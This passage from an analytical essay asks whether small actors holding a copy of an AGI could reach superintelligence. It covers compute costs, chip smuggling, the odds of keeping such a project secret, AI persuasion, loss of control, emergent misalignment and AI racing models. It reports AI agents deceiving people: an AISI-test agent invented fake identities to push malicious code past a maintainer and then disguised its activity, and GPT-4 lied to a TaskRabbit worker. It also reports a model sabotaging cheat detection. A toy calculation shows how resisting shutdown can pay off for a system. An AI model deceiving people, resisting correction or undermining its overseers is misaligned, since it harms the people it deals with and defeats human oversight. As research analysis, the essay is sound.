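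Tadepalli's best estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

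Neither condition depends on the number of chips. If the model is right, a group with 4,000 chips faces the same threshold as a company with 400,000, and after crossing it the group would also accelerate, though from a slower start. But Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, which a small group lacks.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how much that could matter. Suppose a model's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so capability can never exceed T². If a group had a hundredth of the leader's training compute, the ceiling for any new model it trained would be one ten-thousandth of the leader's, and the new model might well be worse than the copy the group already had. The truth is presumably somewhere between this and Tadepalli's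 model.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether the loop is already self-sustaining. They measured capability on Epoch AI's index, and asked how much each extra point would have to raise research productivity for progress to accelerate without more staff or compute. The condition multiplies three quantities and requires the product to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year
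- the increase in research effort from one more point on the index, which is unknown
- the response of capability to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

The unknown quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% a point. The nearest comparison combines figures for two different models. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent, and in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09^16 is roughly 4. This is below the required 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. By their calculation, the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be strengthening.

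This result depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. The researchers' own survey of the evidence includes an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% already observed. But research effort has probably grown much faster than threefold lately, which would raise the threshold again. Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano goes further and expects much faster gains within a year or two. A self-sustaining loop is a serious possibility, but it may not work on a small budget.

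### Two worked examples

The first example concerns running costs and comes from Genewein and colleagues. Suppose a workload costs $1 billion in compute today, perhaps because it involves running a large number of AGI copies for a year. The calculation assumes that:

- the workload stays the same
- better chips make computing 1.5 times cheaper each year
- better software makes it about 3 times cheaper each year
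- both trends continue, and the holder can buy or rent the chips.

Together these give a factor of 4.5, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. At that rate, the $1 billion workload costs about $244,000 after six years, about $15,000 after eight and less than $1,000 after ten. If costs only halved each year, it would cost $15.6 million after six years, which a rich cult could still afford. Prices for AI of a given quality have recently fallen faster than fourfold a year, but some of that comes from competition between suppliers, which can't keep lowering prices indefinitely.

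Today's amount of AI work at today's level of capability becomes cheap over time, but a stronger successor might need far more compute per copy. Still, an AGI holder who can wait six years could buy the amount of AI research that only a large company can afford now.

For the second example, suppose research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power b. If b = 1, half the compute means half the speed. If b is lower, compute matters less, for instance because thousands of copies working in parallel keep making the same discoveries.

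| Holder's share of the leader's compute | Speed if b = 1 | Speed if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |

No one has a good estimate of b. In Whitfill and Wu's model, it equals λ, the penalty for working in parallel, if the holder has the same small share of every input, including human researchers. Researchers can estimate λ from historical data only in combination with how quickly ideas get harder to find.

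The two examples can be combined. Suppose the leader, working at a steady speed, would take two years to get from AGI to ASI. The group starts with 1% of the leader's compute and has a fixed annual budget. The reduction in costs applies to its experiments as well as to running copies, and neither side speeds up through the loop itself.

| Annual fall in the group's computing costs | Time to ASI if b = 1 | Time to ASI if b = 0.5 |
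|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 20 years |
| 1.5-fold (better chips only) | 10.9 years | 8.0 years |
| 4-fold (better chips and software) | 4.1 years | 3.9 years |

If costs don't fall, the project is either hopeless or just slow, depending on b. If they fall fourfold, b makes almost no difference, because the group's compute soon grows enough to outweigh its poor start. But most of that growth comes from better software, and a small group would have to get much of it from other people's published research. These times are only illustrations, and a bottleneck in large experiments could make all of them far too short.

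### Would the leaders get there first?

The usual objection is that a small group with a copy of an AGI wouldn't matter, because the leading companies would have much stronger systems by the time it made progress. In the example above, even a group that got its copy on the day the leader finished its AGI would reach ASI two to nine years after the leader, as long as the group's costs kept falling. If it had to wait half a year for somebody to publish the weights, it would get there even later.

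If AI speeds up AI research, the leading laboratories' advantage could grow. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI researchers join the human ones. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in capability if progress accelerates. On this evidence, a cult or a lone billionaire with 1% of the leader's compute is very unlikely to build the first ASI.

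An actor with fewer resources might still build superintelligence after the leading laboratories do, and the laboratories' advantage would then protect others only if they used it to intervene. There are also three situations in which the laboratories might not be far ahead.

In the first case, the holder is a state or a company close to the frontier. With half the leader's compute, it would progress at 50% to 71% of the leader's speed, so it would need between 2.8 and 4 years to do what the leader does in two, even if its costs did not fall. A government might also concentrate its resources better than a company, because it could put every chip into research instead of using some to serve customers. If the leader used 40% of its chips for research, a state with 40% as many chips could match the leader's research compute by using them all. A state that had stolen the leader's weights would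 also match the leader's capability, at least at the time of the theft.

In the second case, the leaders have paused. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, so that it has the security and governance to stop later if it needs to. Genewein and colleagues write that a large accident could make further progress politically or legally impossible for a time. Either kind of pause might be sensible, but it would bind only the companies that obey it, not somebody with a secret copy. If the leaders stopped at AGI for five years, the group in the example would overtake them after about four years, assuming its computing costs fell fourfold each year. If only chips improved, it would need eight to eleven years. A pause would therefore be much safer if it also stopped companies from publishing ways to make AI cheaper, and safer still if it began before anyone outside those companies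 had an AGI.

In the third, somebody finds a new method that needs few resources. A preprint of November 2026, described in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), gives a faint idea of what one might look like. An open-weight model with 27 billion weights edited some of them directly, without the usual training, on a single chip in a few hours. Its best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems it had not seen from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, and no other team had repeated the result. This is far from a way to reach ASI with few resources, and mainly shows that some research on self-improvement needs so little compute that a small group could do it.

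A breakthrough of this kind would favour a small group only if the group kept it secret or the method gained little from extra compute. Otherwise, a leader that learned of it could apply it with a hundred times as many chips. If the method gained little from extra compute, b in the second example would be close to zero, and a group with 4,000 chips would move almost as fast as a company with 400,000.

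## The people such a project needs

A group with a copy of an AGI and 4,000 chips still depends on other people. Somebody has to pay for the project, sell it chips, house and power them, and check what the system produces. Any of these people could refuse to help, and some could notice what the project is for and report it. How much protection this gives depends on how many people the project needs and how many of them an AI could replace.

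Reporting a request protects the public much better than just refusing it, because a refusal alone does little more than delay a patient buyer who has someone else to ask. Suppose a buyer approaches chip sellers one after another, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing. If one in ten of those who refuse also reports him, he has a 71% chance of finding a willing seller before anyone reports him. If half of them report him, his chance falls to 33%.

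### What each actor needs from others

A small terrorist cell needs the fewest people. If somebody had published an AGI that needed 16 chips per copy, the cell could rent enough chips to run ten copies for about $2.8 million a year, at the price Epoch AI used for Grok 4. It would need a sponsor, a cloud provider and a few technically skilled members, whom it might find among its own believers, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The sponsor could withdraw if it learned what the money was for. The provider could check the customer's identity and close the account if it saw signs of misuse, but it might overlook one small customer among thousands.

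A billionaire's company needs researchers, builders, electricians, banks, a chip supplier, a power company and local officials who issue permits. Most of them would have no reason to object, because the project would look like any other AI company. The researchers are the most likely to understand what they are building. They can also resign, since other companies would hire them.

An authoritarian state can order its citizens to take part in the project. The power company and inspectors answer to the same government, so an official who ignores the project is doing what that government wants. The people who can most safely refuse are abroad, such as chip makers and the employees of foreign laboratories whom the state's spies try to recruit.

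The author lists of frontier AI papers give a rough idea of how many people the work takes. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 people, while the DeepSeek-R1 paper, from a much smaller Chinese company, lists about 200. Such lists include people who contributed little and leave out the builders and chip suppliers. A group that started with a finished AGI would need fewer people than either company, because others would already have done most of the work.

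| What the project needs | Small terrorist cell | Billionaire's company | Authoritarian state | Can AI labour replace these people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A sponsor, or crime | The founder, later banks and investors | The treasury | Partly, since an AI can earn money |
| Researchers | A few members | Dozens to hundreds of employees | Hundreds or thousands, some under orders | Mostly, once AI can do the research |
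| Chips | A seller, unless it rents | A manufacturer, openly | Domestic makers, licensed imports or smugglers | No |
| A place to run them | A cloud provider | A landlord or its own builders | State or military sites | No, apart from office work |
| Electricity | Included in the rent | A power company | A state utility | No |
| Officials | None, if nobody notices it | Permit offices and inspectors | Its own officials | No |
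| An insider at a developer | Only if nobody has published the system | Only if it does not train its own | Perhaps, if hacking fails | No |
| People to act in the world | Members and hired helpers | Employees and contractors | Soldiers, police and officials | Remote work yes, most physical work not yet |

AI would therefore first replace the people who best understand the project. Barnett points out that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. An AGI that could do their work would remove much of this obstacle. The project would still deal with people such as electricians and sales staff, who may see a lot of equipment but have little idea what it is for.

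AI labour can't replace chips. A few factories make nearly all of the best ones, and a holder with a thousand AI engineers would still have to buy them from a supplier. Running more AI workers also takes more chips, so replacing staff with AI makes the project more dependent on its suppliers.

### What the chip smuggling cases suggest

American law forbids selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, so prosecutions for smuggling give some idea of how well sellers and officials stop a forbidden buyer. The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American company that makes servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to divert its servers to China. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the orders came to $2.5 billion and at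 least $510 million worth of servers reached China. If a chip costs $30,000 to $50,000, including its share of the cluster's cost, as Woodward and Rogoyski's figures imply, $510 million would pay for 10,000 to 17,000 chips, at least twice as many as the group with 4,000 chips has.

The contractor has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment alleges that he lied to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that surveillance cameras recorded the preparations to deceive the inspectors. The co-founder has not pleaded guilty, the sales manager is a fugitive, and Super Micro faces no charges.

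Other cases also involve small groups. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes charges against four people over hundreds of chips. Prosecutors cite wire transfers from China. On 1 October 2026 a Californian businessman appeared in court, accused of shipping more than $300 million worth of servers in 2023 and 2024. Three federal agencies are investigating him, and Taiwan had indicted nine people in a separate case the month before, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

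In each of these cases, the authorities acted only after chips had reached China. This can punish smugglers and perhaps deter others, but a project that needed the chips for two years might have finished with them before anyone went to court. Sentences can also be far below the 20-year maximum. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a court sentenced one Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips.

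Nvidia calls the enforcement of export controls "rigorous and effective" and says that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support would be a handicap, because large clusters break down often. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in defending its controls, and losing track of half a billion dollars' worth of servers casts doubt on its claim. Prosecutions also cover only the smugglers who were caught. The prosecutions are most relevant to a sanctioned state, since an American billionaire could buy the chips and a cell could rent the few it needs.

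### How long a project could stay secret

The probability that a project stays secret follows the same formula as the probability that all holders of an AGI show restraint. If each of N participants independently has a probability p of exposing the project in a given year, by accident or on purpose, it stays secret for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). If p is 1%, a project with 20 people has a 67% chance of staying secret for two years, and one with 200 people has a 2% chance.

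The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a similar model in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) to test conspiracy theories such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. He gives the probability of exposure as L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)). At p = 1%, his formula gives 20 people a 69% chance of keeping the secret for two years, and 200 people an 18% chance. It overstates the larger group's chance because the term 1 − (1 − p)^N, which he treats as the expected number of leaks a year, can never exceed one. If 200 people each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the expected number is two.

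The value of p matters far more than the choice of formula. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out:

- the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme PRISM, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years
- the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated for about 25 years after a cure existed
- flawed forensic work at the FBI, exposed six years after a scientist there, Frederic Whitehurst, began to complain.

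He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and he counted as many people as possible as conspirators, including all 30,000 of the agency's employees for PRISM. This gave leak rates of about 4 to 245 per million people per year. Even the highest is a fortieth of the 1% in the first example.

Grimes's leak rates imply that a small conspiracy could stay secret for years, though people often cite him as proof that conspiracies fail. At his lowest estimated rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5% chance of exposure.

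Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that Grimes's data cannot support such estimates. Most of the 30,000 employees had probably never heard of PRISM, so counting them makes those who knew look far more discreet than they were. The effect can be large, as in the FBI case, where Grimes used 500 people although only 28 agents carried out the disputed hair analysis. With 28 people, his method gives a leak rate of 0.44% a year, which is within a factor of about two of the example.

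The table uses the simpler formula, (1 − p)^(Nt), with t set to two years.

| Chance that one person exposes the project in a year | 20 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the example) | 67% | 2% |
| 0.44% (FBI case, 28 people) | 84% | 17% |
| 0.0245% (FBI case, 500 people) | 99% | 91% |
| 0.0004% (PRISM, 30,000 people) | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Hagen's other main objection suggests the true rates could be lower. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that never did, so the sample may contain secrets that were unusually likely to leak. These two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no way to know which is larger. An assessor could reasonably use anything from 0.01% to 1%.

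Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who noticed that none of the three men who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for instance, had not taken part in the misconduct he reported. For an AI project, N should therefore include people who could find out, such as accountants and former employees, but not those who work on the project without knowing its purpose. If only five people at a billionaire's company know that he intends to seize power, and each has a 1% chance of exposing him each year, the secret has a 90% chance of lasting two years, however many engineers he employs.

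Uncertainty about p matters here, as it did for the number of holders. If p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, depending on how loyal the group is, 200 people have a 34% chance of keeping the secret for two years, compared with 2% if p is known to be 1%.

Exposure also doesn't always stop a project. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored them, and the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals. Exposure can also come too late, as when a project needs only two years and becomes public in the third.

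### Police states and AI workforces

A state can lower p, each person's yearly chance of revealing the secret, by punishing disclosure. If fear of prison cut p from 1% to 0.1%, 200 people would have a 67% chance of keeping the secret for two years, the same as 20 people at 1%. But a state project may well have 2,000 people, which would reduce the chance to 2%, the same as for 200 people at 1%. Punishment also does little to prevent accidental disclosure, and it gives people who want to talk a reason to defect.

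The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. From the early 1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat developed these weapons behind a civilian front, with roughly 30,000 employees at its height. Western governments had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Many of the employees did not know what their work was for, which helped to keep the secret. On this evidence, even if a police state could not hide the buildings of a large AI project, it could probably hide the project's purpose for longer than the project would need.

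Replacing people with AI reduces N. If AI did the work of 180 members of a team of 200, the chance of the team keeping the secret for two years at the 1% rate would rise from 2% to 67%. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so they would not add 180 independent risks. If there is a 5% chance that the model would report its holder, and all its copies behave the same way, the chance of keeping the secret falls only from 67% to about 64%. A holder who can alter the weights may be able to reduce that 5%.

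Replacing staff halfway through helps much less, because the people who leave still know the secret. Grimes's original formula missed this kind of problem, and could make a secret look safer as conspirators died or disappeared. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equations so that the chance of exposure never falls over time. If a project dismissed 180 of its 200 people after a year and they all forgot about it, its chance of staying secret for two years would be 11%. If they remembered and remained as likely to talk, the chance would be 2%. Losing their jobs might also make them more likely to talk.

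The secrecy calculation is therefore much more reassuring about a private project that needs many helpers who know what they are working on than about a police state or a small group that first obtains an AI system able to do the research.

### When the system recruits people

An AI could also do the recruiting. Its holder might use it to win over investors, staff or officials, and an AI with its own aims might look for helpers without its holder's knowledge. In both cases, the AI would need to persuade people.

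The best experiments on this are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human, and compared their results with those of people who chatted about something non-political.

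The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points, and AI outdid them by 5.9. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

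AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also persuaded people about as well with false claims as with true ones.

In the fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

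These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months.

Risking prison is also a much bigger decision than giving away part of a £1 bonus. The participants had volunteered to talk to strangers, and nobody asked them to betray an employer. The experiments are good evidence that AI can win over investors or the public in text conversations, but weak evidence that it could persuade an engineer to hand over a model's weights. It might need to be much less persuasive if it could find an engineer who already wanted to hand them over.

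### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure a real person during an AISI test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given several models a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

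In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

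Anthropic later called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. But AISI had given it internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and in some runs had mistakenly led it to believe that it could not solve the task as intended. AISI does not know how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. The incident is strong evidence that current models can come up with the idea of getting humans to do things for them, but it shows little about how often they would do so in ordinary use.

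The refusal offers little reassurance, because AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Human attackers have succeeded with a similar approach. Over more than two years, somebody calling himself Jia Tan won the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to accept more help. The attacker then added a hidden way into other people's computers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that his logins had become slightly slower.

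### Hiring people, and winning their affection

Paying people is often simpler than deceiving them. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, the group that later became METR tested whether the model could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher carried out some of the steps for the model, so GPT-4 was far from hiring staff by itself.

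RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, was designed to let AI agents hire people directly for physical errands. Early press reports described far more people offering their time than agents offering work, and some of the jobs were publicity for AI companies. The site shows that plenty of people will accept an AI as an employer, but not that agents can yet organise a complicated project through them.

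An AI that needed informed accomplices would face the same secrecy problem as a human plotter. If it asked 1,000 people to help with an obvious crime, somebody would almost certainly report it. But it could get a good deal of physical help from people who never learned what it was for, because someone running an innocent-looking errand, such as a courier delivering a box of computer parts, has nothing to report.

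Some people will also act on a system's behalf without being asked. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Those users wanted their chatbot back and had no wish to free it, but their protest changed which models the company kept running.

The easiest person for a system to persuade may be its holder, who talks to it every day and already wants to believe in the project. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people responsible for auditing it. A holder who has replaced 180 colleagues with copies of the system is more likely to keep his secret but, like the coup plotter, has fewer people to check what it tells him.

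## How the people in charge lose control

A holder with few people left to check the system could lose control of it without noticing, while another might give up control deliberately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a broader definition from the same report, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The first of these matters most for states. A government might be able to switch off the system that runs its air defences but not dare to do so in the middle of a war.

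*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can also lose control without an AI gaining it. A system that wrecked a ministry's records and communications would leave the minister unable to govern, even if the system wasn't trying to govern in his place.

### Freeing the system on purpose

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that humans may lose control by choosing to release a highly autonomous system. The person who releases it might be a successionist, who believes AI should succeed humanity, or might pity the system, and would not think anything had gone wrong. They may know very little about what the system does afterwards, because it no longer reports to them. If they change their mind a week later, they can do no more about it than anyone else.

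A freed AI still needs capability and resources to have much effect. An AGI that needs 16 chips per copy has to get them from somebody and keep paying for them, and ChaosGPT achieved nothing despite its ambitious orders. A freed AI may also have no goal of its own. A model trained to be helpful might seek instructions from its former owner. Someone who wants the release to matter therefore has to choose a capable system and probably give it a goal.

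An employee of a leading laboratory who wanted to free a system would have to get past colleagues who would try to stop him, while a member of a cult that wanted the release would face no opposition from the group. Heads of state and founders who hope to rule are the least likely to release a system on purpose, except perhaps when they are about to lose everything anyway.

### Goals that cover the holder too

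An AI system ordered to kill everyone has also been ordered to kill the person who gave the order. Less obviously, a system ordered to let nobody interfere with its mission has also been ordered to stop that person from interfering. A successionist might deliberately give a system the goal of preserving itself, but Bengio notes that self-preservation can also follow from other goals, because a system cannot achieve them if it no longer exists.

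Suppose a system's only goal is to complete its mission, and it would succeed 80% of the time if nobody interfered. The holder has a 10% chance of cancelling the mission, so if the system does not resist, it succeeds 72% of the time. If it first disables the holder's means of stopping it, with a 5% risk of being caught and shut down, it succeeds 76% of the time. In this example, resisting improves the system's odds whenever cancellation is more likely than getting caught, whatever the mission is.

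Real models are not this single-minded, and developers can train them to accept correction. But some of the people who control them would want models that resist it. A general wants a weapon that keeps working when the enemy jams its communications or kills its commanders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate with nuclear weapons even if an attack had destroyed its leadership, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the final step. An AI built to ignore stop orders faked by an enemy might also ignore real ones from its own commanders.

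A system that resists being stopped would seem obedient until the person in charge tried to stop it. Laboratories stop their systems all the time, if only because customers want to cancel tasks, so they have many chances to notice resistance while it is harmless. A terrorist whose plan is going well has little reason to test whether he can stop the system, and one who wants to kill everyone might not care about losing control. A state or a founder would care a great deal, but could still end up with a system they can't stop by demanding one that rivals can't switch off.

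### Training for harm

In experiments on emergent misalignment, training a model to behave badly in one narrow field makes it behave badly in others. These experiments are the main evidence that a terrorist who has a model's weights and trains it on examples of the harm he wants might not get the obedient weapon he expects.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of its flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some of its replies advocated eradicating humanity or suggested violence as a way to make quick money, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

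The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues featured, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, suspect that the choice of questions explains the difference. Training on secure code did not lead to misaligned answers. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

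Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained each model separately on insecure and secure code, repeated the training with a different random starting point, and compared how the models completed 240 unfinished sentences. When one sentence began with the speaker's trust being betrayed, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote that the speaker hunted the person down with a gun. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally affected more (r = 0.67).

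Training on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect and misaligned all 12 models. With insecure code, most models learned the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem with little loss of learning. With medical advice, misalignment appeared less than halfway through training, and the researchers could not avoid it without losing much of what the model was supposed to learn. Training a model for mass killing is presumably closer to the medical case, because the task itself is to hurt people.

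Domingues and colleagues tested eight smaller models on 13 sets of training data. For each of eight kinds of bad behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that deceived in 50% of tests before training and 75% afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 25 points out of a possible 50. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Deception increased in every model, though only barely in Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability rather than hostility, since it also did worse on tests of general skill. The researchers found no clear link between score and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects.

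The kind of training data matters. Domingues and colleagues found that the models they trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight original questions. By contrast, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

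Researchers disagree about the cause. One popular explanation is that the model adopts an evil persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model generalises in a more ordinary way. The closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Putting the same content into a different format roughly halved the effect. If this is right, a model trained for violence would be most dangerous on related subjects, and might seem normal when its holder asked about unrelated ones, such as the weather.

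Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in one model but found it brittle. Just 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, which then seemed to resist being misaligned again. That resistance disappeared once they made the good and bad answers equally long. The trained model also gave harmful answers to harmless questions, while its answers to harmful requests hardly changed. This is a poor result for somebody who wants a weapon, because the model becomes more harmful without becoming more willing to follow his orders.

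A holder who noticed the problem and tried to repair it might only hide it, leaving a model that looks normal in ordinary use. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three common remedies reduced misalignment, but some of it remained and appeared only after certain triggers, including harmless prompts.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short answers graded by other AI models, and a violent answer is weak evidence that a model would plot against its holder. More direct evidence comes from a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. In 12% of trials, the model then sabotaged code intended to detect such cheating. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the wider misalignment largely disappeared. So bad training can make a model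 work against the people supervising it, but it doesn't always, and no one has tested this with an AGI.

The terrorist is the most exposed to this problem, because he trains for harm and probably has the least skill at checking the result. A state could run into it while trying to do something more modest. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defence ministry that tries to make its model refuse fewer requests and accidentally makes it deceive its users. A founder who trains a system to be secretly loyal to him has to train it to deceive everybody else, and it might come to deceive him too. Laboratories also train models on bad behaviour, sometimes by accident, but they can compare many versions and throw away the bad ones.

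### Handing over decisions to keep up with rivals

Some people in charge of an AI would lose control of it while trying to keep control. Suppose an AI makes 20,000 decisions a day and an officer can review only 200 of them, or 1%. If a rival army checks none of its own AI's decisions, it will act faster, and the officer's superiors may tell him to stop slowing things down. Each time they hand a little more of the work to the AI, they see better results. After a few years, they may have nobody left who could do that work without it.

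Christiano acknowledges that refusing to use AI is also risky when others are using it (BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He expects much of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow, so that they will have to rely on AI to check other AI (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*). Humans would then be handing a serious degree of control to AI, even if no one intended to.

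Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show how competition reduces caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of caution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. The variable e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

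Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ, and both teams know it. To overtake, the follower has to choose a level of caution just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader can be no more cautious than Δ/e.

With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.5 allows the leader a caution level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If a spy helps the follower cut the lead to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%, even though the follower still loses the race. If enmity then fell to 0.2, the risk would return to 50%, because the follower would care much less about losing.

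Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with e = 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a caution of 0.5, and the risk is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk averages 67%, because teams choose much less caution when the race is close. Adding teams also raises the risk. Five teams that knew nothing about their capabilities would each choose a caution of 0.2, for a risk of 80%.

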